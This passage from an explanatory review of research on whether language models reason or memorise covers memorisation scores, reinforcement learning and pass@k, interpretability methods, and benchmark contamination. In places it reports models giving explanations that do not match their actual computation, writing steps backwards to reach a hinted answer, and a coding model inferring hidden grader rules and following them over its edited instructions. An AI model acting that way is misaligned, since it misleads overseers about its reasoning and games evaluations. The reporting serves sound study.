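Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test data, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest error possible on any example. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no cases in common. A pair that never occurs in training gives $\Delta = 1$. The theorem's upper limit on the test error is then above $2B$, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed $B$. Problems with 28 operations also give $\Delta = 1$ for Ye's model, which got 96% of them right, so this measure can't explain why one model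 succeeded and the other failed.

The strongest evidence for Zhao's conclusion comes from larger models with ordinary training. After fine-tuning on the letter puzzles, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B solved every puzzle that used a familiar pair of operations. With a new pair, Llama got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. Both models had already learned from earlier training how instructions work, yet they still learned a narrow rule from the puzzles. However, each was fine-tuned on about three million puzzles, which may have trained it not to use what it had learned before.

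Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that letter strings lack the variety and ambiguity of ordinary language, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that their results apply directly to models like GPT-4. GPT-4 could not learn from a few examples to solve their 11-operation problems, so the small model's skill came from extensive practice on one type of problem.

### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

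In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on generated logic puzzles. They knew exactly which puzzles they had added, but not everything in the models' earlier training data.

The puzzles concern knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both the same kind. If Ann were a knave, Ben would have to be a knight, but then his statement would be false. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says that they are different kinds, the answer is reversed, although the method is the same. Xie and colleagues made small changes of this sort to puzzles that a model had solved, and checked whether it could still solve them. From the results they calculated a memorisation score,

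$$\text{score} = \text{Acc} \times (1-\text{CR}),$$

where Acc is the share of puzzles solved and CR is the share of those that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 80% of the puzzles and keeps 60% of those, its score is $0.8 \times (1-0.6) = 0.32$. In other words, out of 100 puzzles it solves 80 and still solves 48 after the change, so 32 may depend on memory.

They may also be ordinary mistakes. A model that remembers nothing, but has an even chance of solving any puzzle, would score $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Comparing scores on training puzzles and unseen ones is therefore more informative. Xie and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models generally scored higher on the training puzzles, with a score of about 0.5 on those with eight people. Models performed better with new wording than with new logic, except when the team redefined knights as liars and knaves as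 truth-tellers. Accuracy then fell almost to zero, perhaps because the models kept to the usual meanings.

But the models also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally helped with puzzles that had more or fewer people. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no working, it solved 52% of new ones. There are about $10^{24}$ different puzzles of this size, so the model can't have memorised the new ones, though it may have learned shortcuts that work on many of them.

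Memorisation and generalisation can rise together because a model may solve many more puzzles overall. Suppose a model early in training solves 30 of 100 training puzzles but fails half of those when they are changed. Its memorisation score is 0.15, and it reliably solves 15 puzzles. Later it solves 90 and fails 30 of those when they are changed. Its memorisation score has doubled to 0.30, but it now reliably solves 60. Llama3-8B followed this pattern. Its memorisation score rose, while the share of solved puzzles that it failed after a change fell.

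Xie and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the correct parts of each answer, since they had reversed only some of the people's roles. But in a five-person puzzle, this procedure leaves an average of two roles correct, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than logic, such as learning how to lay out an answer. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when at least half were right.

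### Does reinforcement learning add procedures?

Much of the success of reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning. This training may teach a model new procedures, or it may mainly select ones the model already uses occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after the training.

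They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on only 2% of its attempts will therefore solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time. The made-up example below shows how reinforcement learning could improve a model's first attempts while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve.

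| | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more mathematics, programming and visual problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

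Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the written working for GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of thought. The base model was also already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly selects existing solutions. By contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger model expanded the range of problems it could solve.

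This fits Kambhampati's account of reasoning compiled into retrieval. But it doesn't show that base models merely retrieve, since the valid solutions they occasionally produced may have come from reasoning. It would also be misleading to call the two models equally capable just because both can solve a problem within 128 attempts. A user who can't check the answers won't know which attempt to trust.

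### Training at the edge of a model's ability

The models that Yue and colleagues tested had probably already seen a lot of similar mathematics, which left reinforcement learning little to add. Zhang, Neubig and a different Yue (2025) therefore ran a controlled test in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on generated arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

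On problems of the original lengths, reinforcement learning raised the share solved on the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised the share of longer problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Training on problems far beyond the model's ability helped little, presumably because the model produced too few correct solutions to reinforce.

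The model also needed some earlier training on the subject. Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When a setting made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, reinforcement learning did not help the model solve problems in it. When two-operation examples from that setting made up 1% of the data, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

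These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than choose among solutions a model already produces fairly often. They don't show that it creates new kinds of step. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.08% of attempts, so it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve the problem in 36% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 128. The model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it would only be using the same steps more reliably.

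Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, each of which used the previous answer. Reinforcement learning helped models with chains of three to five problems if their earlier training included chains of two, but it didn't help at all if they had practised only single problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

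*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning on separate skills often scored above 69% on tests of those skills, but they did not reliably improve on problems that required two of the skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, reached a more positive result with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to make a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, one can make 10 as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5) or as 2 × (3 + (7 − 5)). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had been given in training and build expressions with new structures. They learned balanced structures, like the first expression, sooner than deeply nested ones. Expressions nested on the right, like the second,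 remained difficult, perhaps because a model that writes from left to right has to write "2 ×" before it has worked out the rest. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k misses these differences because it measures whether a model succeeds, not which combinations it has learned.

Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a procedure to harder problems if the model already has the parts and sometimes combines them correctly. There is much less evidence that it can supply a missing part. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that more training and better exploration might produce new strategies. None of these experiments tested the reasoning models of late 2026, which may well differ in both how much they are trained and how they explore during training.

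### Learning from attempts or from examples

Supervised fine-tuning, the alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a model to imitate worked solutions. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, testing five skills separately: calculating, listing all possible cases, simulating a process, recalling facts, and finding errors in a flawed solution.

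Reinforcement learning on mathematics gave the models a fairly even set of skills, whereas supervised training improved some skills and damaged others. After supervised training, the 4-billion-parameter model became about three times as good at finding errors in mathematics, but worse than the base model at listing cases and simulating processes. Supervised training also made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at calculating, simulating and recalling facts. Both methods changed about 98% of the larger model's parameters, and by similar amounts, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Neither method helped much with tasks that required little reasoning.

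Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. But the training text also differed, because the supervised models imitated solutions written by a larger Qwen model, while the reinforcement learning models trained on their own attempts. An unfamiliar style of solution could have disrupted some skills under either objective. Among the supervised models, those that imitated long chains of thought had more even skills than those that imitated short ones, so the way the solutions were written did matter.

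The comparison also relies largely on the shapes of charts, and Bai and colleagues don't give a numerical measure of how even the skills were. Still, their results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. Imitating a stronger model can introduce solutions that the original model would hardly ever have found, though it can somewhat weaken the model's other skills. Reinforcement learning builds on what the model can already do and tends to disrupt it less.

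## Are fitting and reasoning separate inside the model?

Different methods can produce the same answer, so checking only the answers may not show which method a model used. For example, some of the models trained on letter puzzles got every answer right while using the wrong order of operations. Researchers can also examine the computation that leads to an answer. If models only fit, the network should contain no intermediate results that the answer depends on. If fitting and reasoning are separate, researchers should be able to damage one and leave the other largely intact.

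### How researchers read and alter a model's activity

While a model processes text, every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, each list has 1,024 numbers. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated computations, so it means little on its own.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from one of these lists. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Ye and colleagues used probes to predict which quantities a model would need.

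A probe can find only what its designer looks for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity $h$ as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern called a feature, $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. For any one piece of text, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas", based on their own interpretation.

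These tools show what information the activity contains, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activity and see how the output changes. They can silence part of the network, add a pattern to the activity (steering), or copy in activity from a different prompt (patching). Suppose a model is working on 226 − 68, and a researcher patches one layer with its activity from 21 + 17. If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that layer carries information that the answer depends on. If the answer stays the same, the layer may be irrelevant, or other parts of the network may have compensated for the change.

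### Many small rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used patching to find out how four open models do short calculations without writing any steps. In Llama3-8B, the parts of the network they identified accounted for about 96% of the model's performance. Within those parts, about 200 neurons (single units whose activity is one number) per layer accounted for most of this performance.

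Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made numbers in that range more likely as the answer. Other rules depended on only one of the two numbers in the problem, such as whether the first was even. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule of this kind. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but together they favour 158.

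When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the calculations the rule applied to, and usually fell less on others. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a store of answers. In one model whose developers had saved copies throughout training, these rules appeared early and built up gradually, and there was no sign that the model had used a different method before them.

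Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines several partial methods, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When the model adds 36 and 59 without written steps, one path through the network estimates the answer and another works out its last digit. If the estimate narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 would leave only 95.

### Whether small rules add up to a procedure

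Combining narrow rules can be a sound method. Suppose one rule narrows the answer to numbers between 150 and 180, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. A solver that applied enough accurate rules like these would get every sum in its range right, including sums it had never seen. There are about half a million additions with answers up to 1,000, so 3,200 neurons can't be a lookup table with one addition per neuron.

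Some of the rules also involve more calculation than their name suggests. For example, a neuron can activate for results between 150 and 180 only if the network has already roughly subtracted one number from the other.

The rules in Llama3-8B were not fully accurate. For example, a neuron might respond to most even numbers but miss 226. The model reached an answer by combining the support of many such rules, rather than by strict deduction. When it made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant rules, but on average they supported the right answer slightly less strongly than when it answered correctly.

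The rules also don't extend to longer numbers. A rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a six-digit sum. Claude's combination of an estimate and a last digit has the same problem, because the estimate must narrow the answer to a range of ten numbers. That allows an error of about 5% for an answer near 100, but only about 0.0005% for an answer near a million. The carrying procedure doesn't need this precision, because each column is equally easy to add.

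By the definition of reasoning used here, these rules are at best a procedure for a limited range, but that doesn't show that the models lack a general one. Llama3-8B receives any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that carrying requires. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently. When a model writes out a long sum, it needs its internal rules only for the small sums in each column, so the written steps can contain the general procedure.

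### The method used and the method described

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. But the researchers did not find this method in the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for calculating without written steps.

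A chain of thought can be part of the method, as when a model writes out a carry and then reads it back, unlike an explanation given afterwards. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But a chain of thought can also be misleading. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

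Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the calculation could have taken place in parts of the model that the tracing missed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these steps in a substitute for Claude, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. The substitute only approximates Claude, and it gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

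The paper's best-known example has stronger evidence because the team also altered the original model, Claude. Claude completed the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the substitute model, features for Texas linked Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

So the answer depended on an intermediate result, whereas the view that models only fit predicts that it would not. The same computation contained a shortcut that linked Dallas to Austin more directly. Even the two-step route is partly recall, since the model must remember that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model then worked out the connection between the two facts. At least in this case, recall and reasoning contributed to a single answer, and the team could change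 one of the steps without disturbing the rest.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Other researchers have looked for a general division between the two. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activity of four small open models on questions that mainly need reasoning and questions that mainly need memory. They subtracted one average from the other:

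$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

If the activity consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 2) for memory, $r$ would be (2, −1). Activity on a reasoning question should lie further along this direction than activity on a memory question.

The direction separated memory questions from reasoning questions across subjects and in both English and Chinese. The separation was gradual. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along the direction had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle. This fits a scale from memory to reasoning, but a question could also fall in the middle because the model uses two separate methods on it.

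Hong and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of $r$ on reasoning questions and subtracting a multiple of it on memory questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, Gemma2-9B's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on reasoning questions and from 37.5% to 50.1% on memory questions. On the other four tests, the model gained at most 1.6 points. Much of the improvement on MMLU-Pro may therefore have come from something specific to that test, such as its answer format, and less from a general switch between memory and reasoning.

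Steering the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K questions. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly remembered GSM8K. That is plausible, but the altered questions in GSM-Symbolic also contain larger numbers, and any disturbance to a model might lower its scores more on harder questions.

A more basic problem is that reasoning questions and memory questions usually use different words. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction in Qwen3-0.6B's activity separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%. The direction may therefore mostly separate mathematics from trivia.

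Nabi also compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. In that version, the two groups of questions were still almost perfectly separable, but along a different direction. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.45. Two ways of estimating the direction within the original model agreed much better, with an average cosine of 0.85, so the estimation method alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

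So there seems to be no fixed "reasoning direction" that survives training, at least in this small model. But the shift doesn't show that the model began solving problems differently, because the same computation could continue with its information stored in a different arrangement. Nabi altered nothing inside the model and makes no claim about causes.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

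A stronger test of separation is to damage one ability and see what remains. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model that can recite some training passages word for word.

They looked for the relevant weights, the parameters that connect one layer to the next, by estimating how much small changes would affect the model's prediction error. If a small change of size $\epsilon$ in some combination of weights raises the error by about $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\epsilon^2$, then $c$ is the curvature for that combination. Suppose one combination matters only for reciting a single passage out of 10,000. Its curvature might be 100 for that passage and zero for the others, for an average of 0.01. A combination that matters for every passage might have a curvature of 1 for each, for an average of 1.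 Weights used for recitation should therefore have low average curvature, even though they are critical for a particular passage.

The team removed the low-curvature combinations from parts of three of the model's 32 layers. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
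| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Common facts, such as a country's largest city, survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

This is good evidence that recitation and logical reasoning depend on partly different weights. By itself, though, it could just mean that logic questions are easier to answer with a damaged network. The experiments by Russin and colleagues are more convincing because one change mainly harmed memory and another mainly harmed reasoning from the prompt.

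The result for arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same steps and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then added these correctly to get 260, but the edited one got 220.

The model may have memorised many small sums or relied on narrow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found. Merullo and colleagues also accept that rarely used weights could contain a precise and sophisticated mechanism for arithmetic. Low average curvature shows that few texts depend on a combination of weights, but not that those weights store memorised answers.

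A model can also score well on logic problems without reasoning soundly. One problem asked for the value of "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "true" and the edited one "false", which the team presents as an improvement in reasoning. But both models wrongly judged "False or not (True)" to be true. The edited model still reached the right answer because it then applied "and False", which makes any statement false.

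### A tic-tac-toe player without a clear idea of a fork

Reinforcement learning improves scores, but it is less clear what it changes inside a model. Nagar and Tan (2026) studied this in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* using tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can find the best moves in all of them. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the best one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of moves that were legal rose from 12% to 100%, and the share that were best moves rose from 8% to 76%.

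Recall doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained the model without whole groups of positions that are rotations or reflections of each other, it found a best move in 72% of the positions left out and 73% of those in its training data.

They then used probes to see what the model's activity contained just before it began to write. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

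| Information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a need to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Whether two boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The untrained model already contained the simple facts, and training did not make the strategic ones easier to read. Results from a sparse autoencoder were similar. In the middle layers, the stage of the game became much more prominent, while strategic situations and symmetry remained weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model became better at using information stated in the prompt but did not develop higher-level concepts such as symmetry or forks (moves that create two threats at once, so the opponent can't block both).

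The model's play also showed little sign of symmetry. If it had treated rotations of a board as the same position, it would have chosen corresponding moves every time, even when those moves were bad. It did so for only 56.7% of pairs in the symmetry groups it had trained on and 57.7% of pairs in new groups.

But the low figure partly reflects the model's mistakes. On boards with only one best move, the model found that move about 62% of the time. If its mistakes on the two boards of a pair were independent, it would get both right only about 39% of the time, yet its moves matched on about 60% of such pairs. Either it was somewhat consistent across rotations, or both boards in a pair tended to be equally easy.

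A model may also not use information that a probe can read. Probes could perfectly distinguish legal boards from impossible ones, but the model played ordinary moves on both. This is weak evidence because the model hadn't been trained to flag impossible boards, and the probes may have relied partly on the number of pieces. Nagar and Tan got clearer evidence by steering. When they changed the model's internal information about whose turn it was, it never switched to the other player's moves. Dalton found something similar with the carries in a sum.

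The researchers used patching to find where the model selects its move. They took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. Just before the model answered for one board, they replaced its activity at one layer with its activity from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made it play the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So the features that training made prominent in the middle layers don't seem to determine the move on their own.

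Failing to find a concept doesn't prove that it is absent. The researchers tested a fixed list of concepts and looked at 11 of the model's 28 layers. More importantly, their probes read the model's activity before it wrote its chain of thought. In one case, the model then wrote that a certain move would force the opponent to block and lead to a win. It chose the best move, although it had described the board incorrectly. The model may have developed the strategic information while writing, when the probes would have missed it.

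A good player also doesn't need every concept that people use. The program that Nagar and Tan used to find the best moves tries every possible continuation and doesn't need the concepts of a fork or symmetry. The weak signal for guaranteed wins and necessary blocks is more informative, because a sound method has to work these out at some point. But a model that misses the best move about a quarter of the time may lack a clear signal because it hasn't mastered the game. All three models were far smaller than the leading ones, so their missing concepts are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces in a large model.

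## How commercial and open models differ in observed behaviour

Most studies of models' internal activity use open models, so comparisons with commercial models have to rely mostly on test scores and on what the models write.

The common impression that commercial models reason while open models fit benchmarks has some support. Open models often score close to commercial ones on well-known public tests but fall further behind on private tests, whose owners keep the questions secret. We would expect this pattern if developers tuned open models to the public tests.

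Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, holds a milder version of this view. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he presumes that the leading Chinese open models are "focused slightly more on benchmarks" than the leading American commercial ones, because their developers want to seem close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting. He finds them less robust in use, especially with long texts, but not fundamentally different.

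Lambert also suggests how the difference could arise. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic checks. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and the companies behind them, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Open models can therefore keep up on any benchmark that someone can turn into an environment, but may struggle in fields such as law and accounting, where the data are more private. On this account, both groups of models learn in much the same way but are trained on different tasks at different times.

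### How many months open models lag

WeirdML is a private set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In May 2026, its developers used 17 benchmarks to estimate how far open models lag behind commercial ones. They estimated a lag of 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones.

One analysis set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a commercial model first passing each threshold and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that no open model passed until DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis collected about 110 such gaps and smoothed them over time. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

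Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the leading models by an average of only four months from January to May 2026. It combined many benchmarks into one capability index. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

The two methods can give different answers from the same scores. Suppose the best commercial score on a test rises to 12% in January, 17% in April and 24% in July, and an open model scores 22% in October. The open model passes the 10%, 15% and 20% thresholds together, so the threshold method gives gaps of nine, six and three months, an average of six. Epoch's method does not use the older thresholds. It would give a gap of at most three months, since the commercial models were below 22% until July.

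Epoch's rule is also lenient about small differences. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated estimates, each made from a random resample of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Epoch's index requires enough results on public benchmarks, so its lag is best compared with the 4 to 6 months on public tests, and the two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to.

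Epoch estimates longer lags for particular skills, listed in *Open-weight models*. Open models trailed by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and by about 7 months on questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture that September.

A lag in months says little about how a model works. GPT-5 came out nine months before the May 2026 estimates. If GPT-5 reasons, an open model that matches it may reason in the same way. The gap between private and public tests is more relevant, because tuning to public tests could produce it. But it has other possible causes:

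- All three benchmarks that the WeirdML team classed as reasoning tests are private. Open models lagged most on these, so the subject may matter more than the secrecy.
- People who run private tests often reach open models through outside hosting companies, to protect the questions. Faulty hosting can lower a model's score.
- Some benchmarks test more commercial models than open ones. With more attempts, a commercial model is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck.
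- Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and companies whose models take the ARC-AGI tests can see the questions that reach their servers. Any benefit would go to commercial models and lengthen the apparent lag.

The estimates also depend on judgement. When an important model had not been tested on a benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 decided whether to keep the affected gap, and the team overruled it only to restore gaps it had excluded.

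### Test questions that a model recites

Some open models have produced direct evidence of contamination, which is rarer than a suspicious score. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four open base models from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally makes up more questions in the same format. Some of these models instead wrote other questions from the same test, with the right answers, although none of that text was in the prompt.

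Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and then wrote out the next four in order. It also reproduced the original typo "examble". Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any answer options and the official answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's scores with its leaked items marked wrong.

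| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, while the Tencent and DeepSeek models lost less than two points each. ERNIE also recited 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and the other three recited none of it.

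The recitations are very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on test items, because a model could hardly invent whole questions that match a test word for word, including a typing error. The WinoGrande benchmark is an exception because its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model that sees one can guess the other. Each of the four models matched 13% to 14% of it, and Qin and colleagues don't treat those matches as leaks.

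The recalculated scores are harder to interpret, because a model might have solved a leaked question anyway. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but counting the recited items as wrong capped it at 19.9%. ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite and 92% of those it did. It may therefore be good at school arithmetic without recall, or it may have trained on the other questions too and not recited them in this test, which seems quite possible for a model that recited four-fifths of the set. The recalculated average shows how much of a score could depend on leaked items, and ERNIE's real ability may be well above that average.

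A low leak rate doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. The test misses paraphrases, and a model may have trained on an item without reciting it.

Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't offer the base models. This makes leaks easier to find in open models, and may have contributed to the impression that only open models have them. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, because it was increasingly contaminated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses contamination in the commercial models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

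### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

Benchmaxxing is harder to detect than a leak because the model has not seen the test items. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests for it by altering 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Some alterations are as small as requiring lowercase filenames, while others change the code the model starts from. The reference solutions and automatic checks change to match. Lo and Lo found that many models did much worse on the altered tasks.

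Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two open models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 8% of DeepSWE's tasks earlier in 2026, but the smaller version of its successor solved 75.8% a few months later. Real progress, a different setup and practice aimed at the benchmark could all have contributed. Leaked solutions are an unlikely cause, at least at first. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the relevant public projects. But later models could still have practised on similar tasks.

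An altered task may also be harder than the original. If Kimi-K3.1-Pro handled the original requirements as well as before but missed the new one one time in five, its score would fall from 83.8% to about 67%, close to the observed result. Missing a requirement that often would suggest the model was following habit if the requirement was only to use lowercase filenames. If the starting code has changed, the model may make more errors because the task takes more work. With only 89 tasks, the size of each drop is also uncertain by several points.

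The rerun included no commercial models, so it doesn't show that open models depend more on familiar tasks.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests models on computer tasks and grades the results with hidden checks. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules from these checks as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

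In one task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions set no limits for the voices, but when Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the same four vocal ranges as the hidden checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so this example is not conclusive. Across 66 tasks, however, the model listed at least one apparent hidden rule in 34, compared with six for Kimi K3. When the models worked without being asked to list anything, the counts were nine and one out of 63. An automatic judge identified the rules, and some matches may be good guesses about what a sensible checker would test. But both models could have guessed, so guessing doesn't easily explain why the newer one produced so many more.

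Moonshot made both of these models and both are open, so the difference between them must come from how it trained them, not from whether people can download the weights.

### Scrambled mathematics problems

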